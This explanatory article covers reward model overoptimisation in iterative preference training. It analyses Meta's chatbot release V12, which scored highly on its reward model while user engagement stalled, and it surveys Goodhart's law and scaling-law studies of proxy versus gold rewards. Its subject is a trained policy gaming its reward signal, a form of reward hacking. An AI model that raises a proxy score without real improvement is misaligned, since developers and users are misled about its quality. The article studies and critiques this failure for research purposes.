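# Reward model overfitting in iterative preference optimisation and how to detect it

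## Preference training in rounds and how each round is scored

Iterative preference optimisation is a way of improving a chatbot in repeated rounds. In each round, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that the second model scores highly. The developer then releases the new version and gathers comparisons of its responses. When the training step uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make rewarded behaviour more frequent, practitioners call the procedure iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general recipe as alternating between learning a reward and training on it, which researchers have applied to games and robotics as well as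 to language.

The chatbot being trained is called the *policy* because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for producing a response to a prompt. The *reward model* is the model that predicts people's choices. It is needed because training requires a judgement of every response the policy tries, and people couldn't supply nearly that many.

Developers take a risk if they also use the reward model to judge whether a round of training went well. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a release of Meta's social chatbots that scored far higher than its predecessor on the reward model, although user engagement did not rise.

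### From live chats to the next release

Meta's product lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released a new version every three to six weeks. Each round began with conversations from the version then in use. The team filtered these conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped any one character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters would not dominate.

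Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and picked the more engaging one. Some judged finished conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves and chose at every turn. The team also filtered the pairs by their differences in length and emoji count, since a reward model can easily learn to score those instead of quality. The team then fitted reward models to the comparisons, trained a new policy, evaluated the candidates, released the best one, and used its conversations to start the next round.

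*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a simplified version of the same loop for experiments and explains why the loop is repeated. Training changes what the policy writes, so a reward model trained on the old policy's responses ends up scoring text unlike anything in its data. New comparisons of the latest policy's responses are meant to fix this mismatch.

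### Turning comparisons into a score

People supply choices, but training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

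If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. If A scores 2 points higher, the prediction rises to 88%.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing its word-predicting output with one that produces a single number, and training it so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair of responses is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores response A one point above response B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's, if necessary until B's is higher.

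This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and scores on different prompts need not be comparable. Meta's team ran into this problem when it tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores. Longer conversations got lower scores whatever their quality, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

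The fitted model also predicts human preferences only roughly. In a controlled experiment by Nie and colleagues, reward models matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time and the unanimous choice of three annotators about 71% of the time. Much of the gap between those figures comes from disagreement among annotators, which no reward model could remove.

### Training the policy on preferences

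The simplest method is rejection sampling. The policy generates many responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more is common, according to Lambert), the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. It uses a fixed set of compared pairs and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the policy's starting point. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit Bradley-Terry reward, in which a response's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability under the policy and its starting probability.

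Reinforcement learning generates new responses from the policy throughout training and scores each one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an additional model estimates the expected score, and training makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and the others less likely. PPO also limits each update. Once a response has become, say, 20% more likely than when the policy generated it, the update stops increasing its probability.

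Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the additional model and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so GRPO assigns them values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its value. Any constant that the reward model adds to all scores on a prompt cancels out, which suits Bradley-Terry scores.

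Meta combined all of these except PPO. It used rejection samples in the first stage of fine-tuning and a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning, at first with an online form of DPO and later with GRPO, was the main method for raising engagement. The reward model therefore influenced the policy at least twice, through the selection of fine-tuning examples and the scoring of outputs during reinforcement learning.

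Left alone, reinforcement learning will chase the score wherever it leads. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the policy as it stood before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity the policy maximises becomes:

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), averaged over the policy's own responses, is the *KL divergence*, measured in nats. At 0 nats the two models behave identically. At 1 nat, the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. At 10 nats, they are about 22,000 times as likely.

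The penalty can be very light. Wolf and colleagues set β at 0.0001 in their simulations, so moving 10 nats from the reference subtracts only a thousandth of a point from the score. By comparison, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% preference rather than 50%. The penalty's effect also depends on the reference. Meta used a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, so the reference moved with the policy. Such a penalty slows the policy's movement more than it limits how far the policy can eventually move.

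### The reward-model win rate

After producing a candidate version, the developer has to decide whether it is better than the old one. The easiest measure to compute is the *reward-model win rate*. Both versions respond to the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response higher. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

Each round's win rate always compares the new version with its predecessor, so a version that follows a bad release can score well just by regaining the quality that release lost. Win rates also can't be safely combined across rounds, because the developer retrains the reward model between rounds and each win rate comes from a different scale. If a single Bradley-Terry scale applied to all five rounds, five successive win rates of 60% would imply that the fifth version beats the original on about 88% of prompts.

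A win rate also ignores the margin of each win. If a new version scores 0.1 points higher than the old one on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that humans would prefer it only 52.5% of the time. A small, consistent lead can therefore produce a high win rate, and a stylistic habit that the reward model slightly favours would be enough to create that lead.

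A more serious problem arises when the scoring model resembles the one used in training. Nie and colleagues guided reinforcement learning with a *pointwise* reward model, which scores one response at a time, and then calculated win rates with the same kind of model. They also reported win rates from a *pairwise* model, which reads both responses together and picks one. Training never optimised the policy against the pairwise model's score, so that score is somewhat independent. But both models started from the same version of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, and were trained on the same pool of comparisons, so they are likely to share any errors in that pool.

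When the reward model used in training is also used to compute the win rate, a result above 50% mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The policy is trained to raise that model's score, so successful training raises it whether or not people like the result.

Meta kept the evaluation prompts separate from the training prompts. This protects against a policy that has only learned good responses to particular prompts, but not against a scorer that makes the same errors on new prompts as on old ones.

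Before the public launch, the team also had people compare responses from the new and old versions at each turn of a conversation. One of the two responses was chosen at random to continue the conversation, so that neither version's responses would determine its direction alone. The team stopped reporting these human comparisons after launch, when it could test on real users.

### The live test

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the new version. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic and measured for a week. Its two live metrics were engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is essentially the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of activity among users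 who were active at all.

The result is a *lift*, the percentage change relative to the old version:

lift = 100 × (average for the new version / average for the old version − 1)

If users of the old version are active 2.00 days a week on average and users of the new one 2.05, the lift is 2.5%. Both averages come from samples, so the lift needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Meta used Fieller's theorem, which suits ratios. The resulting interval contains every value of the true ratio that is consistent with the data at the 95% level.

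If each average in the example has a standard error of 0.02 days, the interval for the 2.5% lift runs from −0.3% to 5.3%. This includes zero, so the test has not established any improvement. With four times as many users, the standard errors halve, the interval shrinks to between 1.1% and 3.9%, and the same lift becomes statistically significant. Real tests are often inconclusive. For example, one of Meta's small trials before launch gave a depth lift of 2.1% with an interval from −1.7% to 6.0%.

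Each round's win rate is available within hours or days at little cost, while measuring its lift takes a week of exposing real people to the new version, so it is tempting to use the win rate to guide decisions.

### Overfitting or overoptimisation

Practitioners tend to say that the policy has overfitted the reward model when the win rate rises but users are no better off. In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern, so its results improve on the training data and get worse on new data for the same task.

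*Overoptimisation* is a different failure from overfitting. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often falls. Lambert says that an overfitted model fails to generalise to new examples, whereas an overoptimised one really has become better at what the score rewards, but "the metric itself was never quite right". In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the book, he adds that the gain in score also holds up on validation data.

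If a pupil has memorised the answers to last year's exam, new questions will expose her. They won't expose a pupil who has learned that the examiner gives marks for length, because she will do well on any paper that examiner marks. A different examiner might reveal the problem.

By this standard the production failure is overoptimisation, and calling it overfitting looks like a mistake. But even researchers who study the subject closely use the terms loosely. Wolf and colleagues define overoptimisation as a process in which models "overfit to the reward function", while *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) lists reward overfitting and overoptimisation in its subtitle as two things to mitigate.

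The confusion is understandable because two models are learning, and one trains against the other. The reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. It can overfit them in the textbook sense, or it can be accurate on the kinds of response it has seen and wrong about the rest. The policy then drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. The policy appears to generalise, since it scores highly on old and new prompts alike, but the reward model has failed to generalise from the responses that annotators compared to the ones that the new policy writes. Nie and colleagues use "overfitting" in roughly this sense to describe their failed release, in which the policy had come to suit the particular user traffic on which the reward model had trained.

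Lambert's distinction is therefore clear for the policy but less clear for the whole system. A metric can be wrong because annotators' choices never matched what users wanted, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix that. It can also be wrong because the reward model is unreliable in regions where it has little data, in which case more comparisons there should help. Both faults look the same in the win rate, and testing on new prompts will not reveal either one if the same reward model scores the responses.

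## A documented case: Meta's social chatbots and version 12

On 25 November 2024, Meta released version 12 (V12) of the language model behind its AI characters. V12's win rate on user traffic was 70.7%, the highest of any version in the series. In the live test, people who got V12 were active on almost exactly as many days as people who got the older model, but the active users engaged about 3% less.

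Nie and colleagues published these figures in March 2026, together with those of the fourteen other versions that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. For the eight versions released after the public launch, they report both reward-model win rates and live lifts. These data support some, but not all, of the lessons that Meta drew from V12.

The product was AI Studio, which Meta opened to the US public on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). V1 to V7 came before the launch and V8 to V15 after it. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, and it is moving the existing ones to newer models, so the figures come from a phase of the product that has ended.

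### How Meta built each version

The team started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned it on good responses to chats with users and Meta's own testers, safety examples, examples of using tools such as image generation, fixes for particular faults, and some of the data that had originally turned Llama 3.1 into an assistant.

Most of the good responses came from rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model generated some of these, and others came from a series of 405-billion-parameter models that Meta trained in the same way. The larger models cost too much to run for the public, but they could still supply training examples. For each prompt, the team picked the most suitable model and kept its highest-scoring response only if the score passed a fixed threshold.

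Reinforcement learning came last, after the small DPO stage. The team took real conversations, preferably recent ones, cut each off at some point, and trained the policy to write the next response without simulating the rest of the conversation. The policy therefore learned to write single responses that the reward model would score highly, whereas the live metrics measure what people do over a week. A response can score highly and still make the conversation less worth returning to, and this training step would not detect that.

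The team also used the reward model to help choose prompts. Low average scores had proved a poor guide to difficulty, so the team looked for prompts on which the policy's responses received widely varying scores, reasoning that a hard prompt produces some good answers and some bad ones. This is sensible if the scores are right, but if the reward model has a quirk, scores can also vary widely because only some responses trigger it. Training would then concentrate on those prompts.

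Before each release, the candidate had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The team also ran general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but these gave little warning about V12. Between V11 and V12, the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, moved from 85.2% to 85.1%, and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems stayed at 58.3%. One coding score fell from 66.6% to 59.2%, but V14 scored even lower on that test and was one of the best releases.

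### The scorers and the live metrics

The pairwise reward model was slightly more accurate than the pointwise kind that guided training. In the experiment with three annotators per comparison, pairwise models agreed with unanimous choices 72% to 73% of the time, against about 71% for pointwise models. Models that had not trained on the experiment's data agreed 67% of the time. Training on the annotators' choices therefore raised agreement by four to six percentage points, a modest gain given how heavily the chatbots were optimised against the reward model.

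The live breadth metric averages over everyone in the test group, while the depth metric averages only over active users, so depth can fall even if nobody writes less. Suppose that 50 people in the old version's group send 40 messages each. In the new version's group, 50 people do the same, but the new version also attracts five light users who send 10 messages each. The average per active user drops from 40 to 37.3, a depth lift of −6.8%. This probably doesn't explain V12's result, since extra users would also have raised breadth, and V12's breadth barely moved.

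### Eight releases side by side

The lifts and win rates below are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the lifts in brackets. The last column is the user win rate minus the internal win rate, both from pointwise models. Nie and colleagues give pairwise win rates only from V12 onwards.

| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Internal win rate | User win rate | Pairwise win rate | Gap |
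|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 Aug 2024 | −0.38 (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 49.7 | 52.2 | – | 2.5 |
| V9 | 11 Sep 2024 | 1.73 (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 59.4 | 53.6 | – | −5.8 |
| V10 | 30 Sep 2024 | 2.09 (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 65.8 | 63.7 | – | −2.1 |
| V11 | 25 Oct 2024 | 4.47 (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 63.7 | 66.5 | – | 2.8 |
| V12 | 25 Nov 2024 | 0.05 (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 43.7 | 70.7 | 66.8 | 27.0 |
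| V13 | 5 Jan 2025 | 2.12 (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 57.3 | 58.8 | 59.9 | 1.5 |
| V14 | 14 Feb 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 57.3 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 10.8 |
| V15 | 25 Mar 2025 | 0.41 (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 50.3 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 |

The paper's headline claim is that seven of the eight releases had a positive lift. That is true of either metric taken alone, but the exception is V8 on breadth and V12 on depth. The seven positive results on breadth include V12's lift of 0.05%, and the seven on depth include a lift for V8 that chance could easily have produced. Only six releases had positive estimates on both metrics, and four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both.

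Calling V12 a failure also overstates the certainty of its loss. The confidence interval for depth only narrowly excludes zero. If V12 had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would occur by chance in about one test in 28, and the table reports sixteen tests.

The evidence that V12 brought no improvement is much stronger. Its breadth interval is the narrowest of the eight and excludes a gain of even half a percent. The reward model preferred V12 on seven prompts out of ten, so the lack of improvement is striking whether or not users were worse off.

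The next release, V13, had a depth lift of 19.4%, some of which may have been recovery from V12's 2.9% loss. If V12 was still in production when Meta tested V13, undoing that loss would account for a lift of about 3%. V13 would still have been about 16% ahead of V11, so most of its gain was new.

### Meta's explanation and its rule

Meta compares its method to climbing a hill with a map. The hill is live engagement, which the team can't train on directly because nobody can calculate how a small change to a model's parameters would alter the number of people who return next week. The team can calculate how each small change affects the reward model's score, so the reward model serves as the map. Annotators' comparisons supply some points on the map, and the reward model estimates the terrain between them.

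The team believes that training pushed V12 beyond the reward model's reliable range, into responses on which the reward model had low confidence. It bases this on the split between the two win rates. V12 gained on user traffic, which the reward model had been trained on, but lost ground on internal traffic, so the team concluded that the policy had overfitted to one dataset instead of improving in general. The team also blamed V12's use of emojis, and changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them.

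The split is real, but the claim about the reward model's confidence is an interpretation. A pointwise score doesn't indicate confidence, and the published table contains no other measure of it. Lambert regards it as an open research question which errors in fitting a reward model or training a policy lead to failures of this kind, and Meta's figures don't identify the errors behind V12's.

Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. The team was also to treat an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the internal and user win rates, as a red flag. Nie and colleagues say that V13, V14 and V15 kept to these limits, and they take the return of good results as validation of the rule.

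### The 65% limit against the table

The two releases with the largest breadth lifts both exceeded the 65% limit on user win rate. V14 had the largest lift and a win rate of 68.1%. V11, the last release before the failure, had the second-largest lift and a win rate of 66.5%. The paper's statement that successful versions stayed between 50% and 65% is therefore wrong for these two releases.

If Meta had strictly applied the 65% limit to the user win rate from the start, it would have stopped one bad release and two of its best. The three releases above the limit had an average lift of 4.4% in breadth, even with V12 included, and 8.8% in depth. The five below it averaged 1.2% and 6.6%. Using the 60% target as a strict cut-off looks even worse, because it would also have excluded V10, which improved both metrics.

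Several other rules are possible with the same data:

| Rule | Releases flagged |
|---|---|
| User win rate above 65% | V11, V12, V14 |
| Any reported win rate above 65% | V10, V11, V12, V14 |
| User win rate above 70% | V12 |
| Pairwise win rate above 65% (V12 to V15 only) | V12 |
| Internal win rate below 50% | V8, V12 |
| User win rate over 15 points above internal | V12 |

The team may have had the pairwise score in mind when it wrote that V13 to V15 complied with the 65% limit. On that score, V14 reached 64.0%, which is below the limit, and V12 reached 66.8%, which is above it. But the team introduced the limit while discussing V12's 70.7%, which is a pointwise figure, and it never says that the limit applies only to the pairwise model.

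The paper also gives some support to the 70% rule. In a separate passage on models that predict users' reactions, the team says its approach keeps win rates below 70%. At least V13, V14 and V15 stayed below that limit on every score. It is unclear from the paper whether 65% was the aim and 70% the practice, or whether the two numbers apply to different scores. Another lab that adopted the 65% limit would be copying a number that Meta exceeded successfully.

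Neither alternative separates V12 from V14 by much. The gap is 2.6 points on the user win rate and 2.8 points on the pairwise one, and the table gives no intervals for win rates. If the team had used 1,000 prompts, each figure would have a sampling error of nearly 3 points either way. A 70% limit classifies V12 correctly because the limit was chosen using V12's result.

The good results after V12 don't do much to validate the rule either. Before the rule, one of five post-launch releases had failed. If every release had a one-in-five chance of failing and the rule had no effect, Meta would still have had a 51% chance of three releases in a row without a failure. V15, which complied with the rule by the widest margin, had no significant gain in breadth.

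### Whether higher win rates went with larger gains

Over most of the table, releases that scored better with the reward model tended to do better with users. Across the seven releases other than V12, the correlation between user win rate and breadth lift is 0.85, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 that there is no linear relation. A cap on the win rate, by contrast, assumes that a high score is a bad sign, at least beyond some point.

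Adding V12 cuts the correlation to 0.50. For depth, the figure falls from 0.55 to 0.11.

Eight points are too few to support firm conclusions. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which is compatible with a strong relation or with none. The interval around 0.85 is also wide, from about 0.3 to 0.98. The win rates are not strictly comparable either, because Meta retrained the reward model between rounds.

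The pattern resembles overoptimisation, since breadth lift rises with the win rate up to 68.1% and collapses at 70.7%. But the collapse appears in only one release, V12, and an ordinary mistake in that release, unrelated to its high win rate, would have produced the same eight data points. A second version above 70% would have helped decide between these explanations, but Meta's new rule gave it good reason not to make one.

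### The gap between the two win rates

The third part of Meta's rule, the warning about divergence, holds up much better. V12's user win rate was 27 points higher than its internal win rate. The next largest gap was 10.8 points, for V14, and no other release had a gap of more than 6 points in either direction. The choice of prompts could explain the difference between 68.1% and 70.7%, but a 27-point gap is far too large for that in any sample of reasonable size.

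The user win rate rose with each version from V8 to V12, from 52.2% to 53.6%, 63.7%, 66.5% and 70.7%. The paper describes the V12 figure as a spike, but the last increase was smaller than the one from V9 to V10. The internal win rate changed abruptly at V12, falling 20 points from 63.7% to 43.7%, which meant the reward model preferred the old version. Someone watching only the user win rate would have seen a good trend continuing.

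All five releases with an internal win rate of 57.3% or more had significant breadth gains, and the three at 50.3% or less (V8, V12 and V15) had none. If the win rate were unrelated to breadth, the chance of such a clean split among eight releases would be 1 in 56.

That figure makes the internal score look better than it is, because it comes from searching a small table for patterns after the results were known. A rule chosen in advance and tested on new releases would deserve more trust, and the same applies to a rule based on the gap. Any threshold between 11 and 27 points would have flagged V12 but not V14, which had the second-largest gap and the largest breadth gain, so the table doesn't show where a developer should set the threshold.

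Anyone copying the check also needs to know what Meta compared, but the paper describes the comparison in two ways. In the main text, "internal" and "user" refer to the traffic on which Meta measured the win rate, which suggests that one reward model scored responses to two sets of prompts. A figure caption instead describes two reward models, one trained on internal traffic and the other on user traffic.

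If the prompts differed, V12 wrote responses that the reward model scored highly in users' conversations and poorly in testers' conversations. Testers' chats are unlike ordinary ones, and in some of them employees and specialists deliberately made it slightly difficult for the model to stay in character. V12 might have specialised in the kinds of conversation that were most common in its training. The gap would then show that the policy was narrow, but not that the reward model was wrong about the user conversations, which are the ones that matter for live engagement.

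If the reward models differed, the evidence against V12 is more direct. In that case, training raised the score from a reward model trained on user traffic, while the score from one with different training data fell. A real improvement should raise both scores, so a 27-point split would suggest that the policy had learned preferences specific to one reward model.

The first account seems somewhat more likely, because elsewhere in the same table, such as in the rows for needless refusals, the labels "internal" and "user" refer to sets of prompts. But the team also calls the two win rates "reward signals", which fits the second account better. The difference matters because a lab would need to collect a second set of prompts to follow the first account, but train another reward model to follow the second.

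Public discussion has not cleared this up. By April 2026, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Nie and colleagues had only two comments, one introducing the work and the other an automated list of similar papers. The page links to no released models or data, so an outsider who wants to check V12 has little beyond the published figures.

### Other things that changed between releases

An A/B test can't show which of the differences between two versions produced a lift, and Meta's releases differed in many ways at once.

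V9 let users request images, and the team attributes V9's entire 1.7% gain in breadth to this feature. In V10 the model began adding images without a request. The team names this as the main cause of V10's further 2.1% gain, while acknowledging that other improvements contributed. These two versions therefore provide very little evidence about whether better-scoring text increases engagement. At some stage the team also replaced online DPO with GRPO, which raised breadth by 1.5% in a separate A/B test.

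V14 is the most important case because it is the strongest evidence against the 65% limit. In V14, Meta also largely fixed a fault in V13, which too often failed to answer users in their own language. V13 matched the user's language 58% of the time for Spanish and 45% of the time for Hindi written in Latin letters. V14 raised these figures to 92% and 90%.

People who write in Spanish and get a reply in English have an obvious reason to leave, so this repair may account for a good part of V14's 8.8% breadth lift. It may also explain the 68.1% win rate. The team had collected extra comparisons to correct a reward model that favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, and a corrected model should score V14's responses higher wherever V13 had used the wrong language. In that case, the win rate was high because V14 was much better on many prompts. A cap on the win rate can't distinguish this kind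 of improvement from a high score that a policy gets by exploiting the reward model's errors.

V12 may have differed from other versions in using Meta's *user-signal models* as a direct target for reinforcement learning. These models predict from a conversation whether the user will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting. The team concluded that they have too many biases to be used this way, and it cites "failure of the V12 experiment" as one reason for using them only to rank candidates in rejection sampling. This suggests that V12 had been trained against them, though the team never says so outright.

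If that reading is right, V12 had a different target from its predecessors, so it is not a clean example of a policy trained too hard against a preference reward model. Removing that target may have fixed the problem, with the win-rate limit contributing little. The user-signal models would not have revealed it. In a small study, their scores kept rising from V7 to V12, and their win rates resembled those of the preference reward model. Predicted user reactions and predicted annotator choices both improved for a release that did not measurably increase how often users came back.

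## Why the reward model's score can rise while real quality falls

A training run can produce a release like V12 without any malfunction. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

The more responses a reward model chooses from, the more likely they are to include one that it badly overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answered the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model picked the best answer. The small model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a score of 0.23, and an answer about a tornado from 100, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

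Results for a single question are erratic, so the pattern becomes clear only in averages over many prompts. For example, from 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about a pothole that the larger model rated slightly above the sponge answer.

It is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, concerned monetary policy: a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

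- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks the goal.
- **Causal:** someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, manipulates the measure.

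Gao and colleagues attributed their results mainly to the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. They expected causal effects to look much like noise, and thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies.

### Noise shrinks gains but does not reverse them

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality X plus an error Z, and that the error has nothing to do with the quality. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the average real gain behind a gain in score is:

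real gain = gain in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, quality accounts on average for 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of how far a score is above average. A response that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better, and the remaining point is error. A response that scores 6 points above average is, on average, 4 points better.

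If real improvement makes up a fixed share of any gain in the reward model's score, more optimisation always improves quality. Noise that leaves this share fixed can explain why a release improves less than expected, but not why it is worse than its predecessor.

Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an imperfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that quality will eventually fall.

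Letting the error be correlated with quality doesn't change much either, provided that both remain normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the real share for this case. With C as the covariance between quality and error, it is:

(Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2C)

In the example above, a covariance of 0.3 lowers the real share from 67% to 62%, and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 78%. The share stays positive as long as quality varies more than the error does. Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as the score cutoff rises, the correlation between score and quality among the responses above it shrinks to zero, even though their average quality keeps rising. The score may therefore be nearly useless for ranking a policy's best responses but still be a good training target.

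### Errors that depend on the kind of response

For quality to fall, the reward model has to be less reliable for some responses than for others. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses, those more than one unit from the average, exactly right. For the responses in between, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2.

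Responses that score 1.5 then have an average quality of 0.89. The average falls to 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.29 at a score of 4. Responses with a true quality of 4 are so rare that more than 99% of the responses scoring 4 are ordinary ones that the reward model overrated by chance. Selecting for scores of 4 therefore gives worse responses than selecting for 1.5, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality.

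A reward model is likely to be least reliable on responses unlike those it trained on. This is the extremal variant, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then makes the policy's answers longer than any in the data. At that point extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional failures come from noise, even in familiar cases, while extremal failures come from applying a pattern outside the range where anyone has checked it.

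### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they ran a simulation. They replaced the human judges with a *gold reward model* of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

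They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO and using *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n is the selection step of rejection sampling, without the fine-tuning that would follow. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Two simple formulas describe the gold score R. They use a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

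reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means errors offset the gain sooner. The team fitted both separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight with the same symbol in the training objective.

The team found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

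Gao and colleagues link the two parameters to the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise. They think β mostly reflects extremal failures. Noise alone would not have made the gold score fall.

### Where the peak lies

The gold score peaks where one more small step away from the starting point gains nothing. For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at:

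d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point the gold score equals β × d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The table also includes a proxy score that rises by one point per unit of d, a simplification of what the team observed.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
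| 12 | 144 | 12 | 0.07 |

By d = 12 almost all of the gain in gold score is gone, although the proxy score is higher than ever. The gold curve is also fairly flat near its peak. Between d = 3 and d = 6 the proxy score doubles, while the gold score goes from 1.68 to 1.79 and back to 1.70. Changes that small would be hard to detect in a live test, so a developer could pass the peak without noticing.

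Suppose a developer releases the policy at d = 4.5 and later the one at d = 8. The proxy score rises by 3.5 points, while the gold score falls by 0.44. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the newer version's predicted win rate against the older one is 97% under the proxy model but only 39% under the gold model.

For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). Distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore a poor guide to the safe number for another.

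### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger proxies produced higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Even a small reduction in β moves the peak much further out, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. In the example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the gold score there from 1.79 to 3.1.

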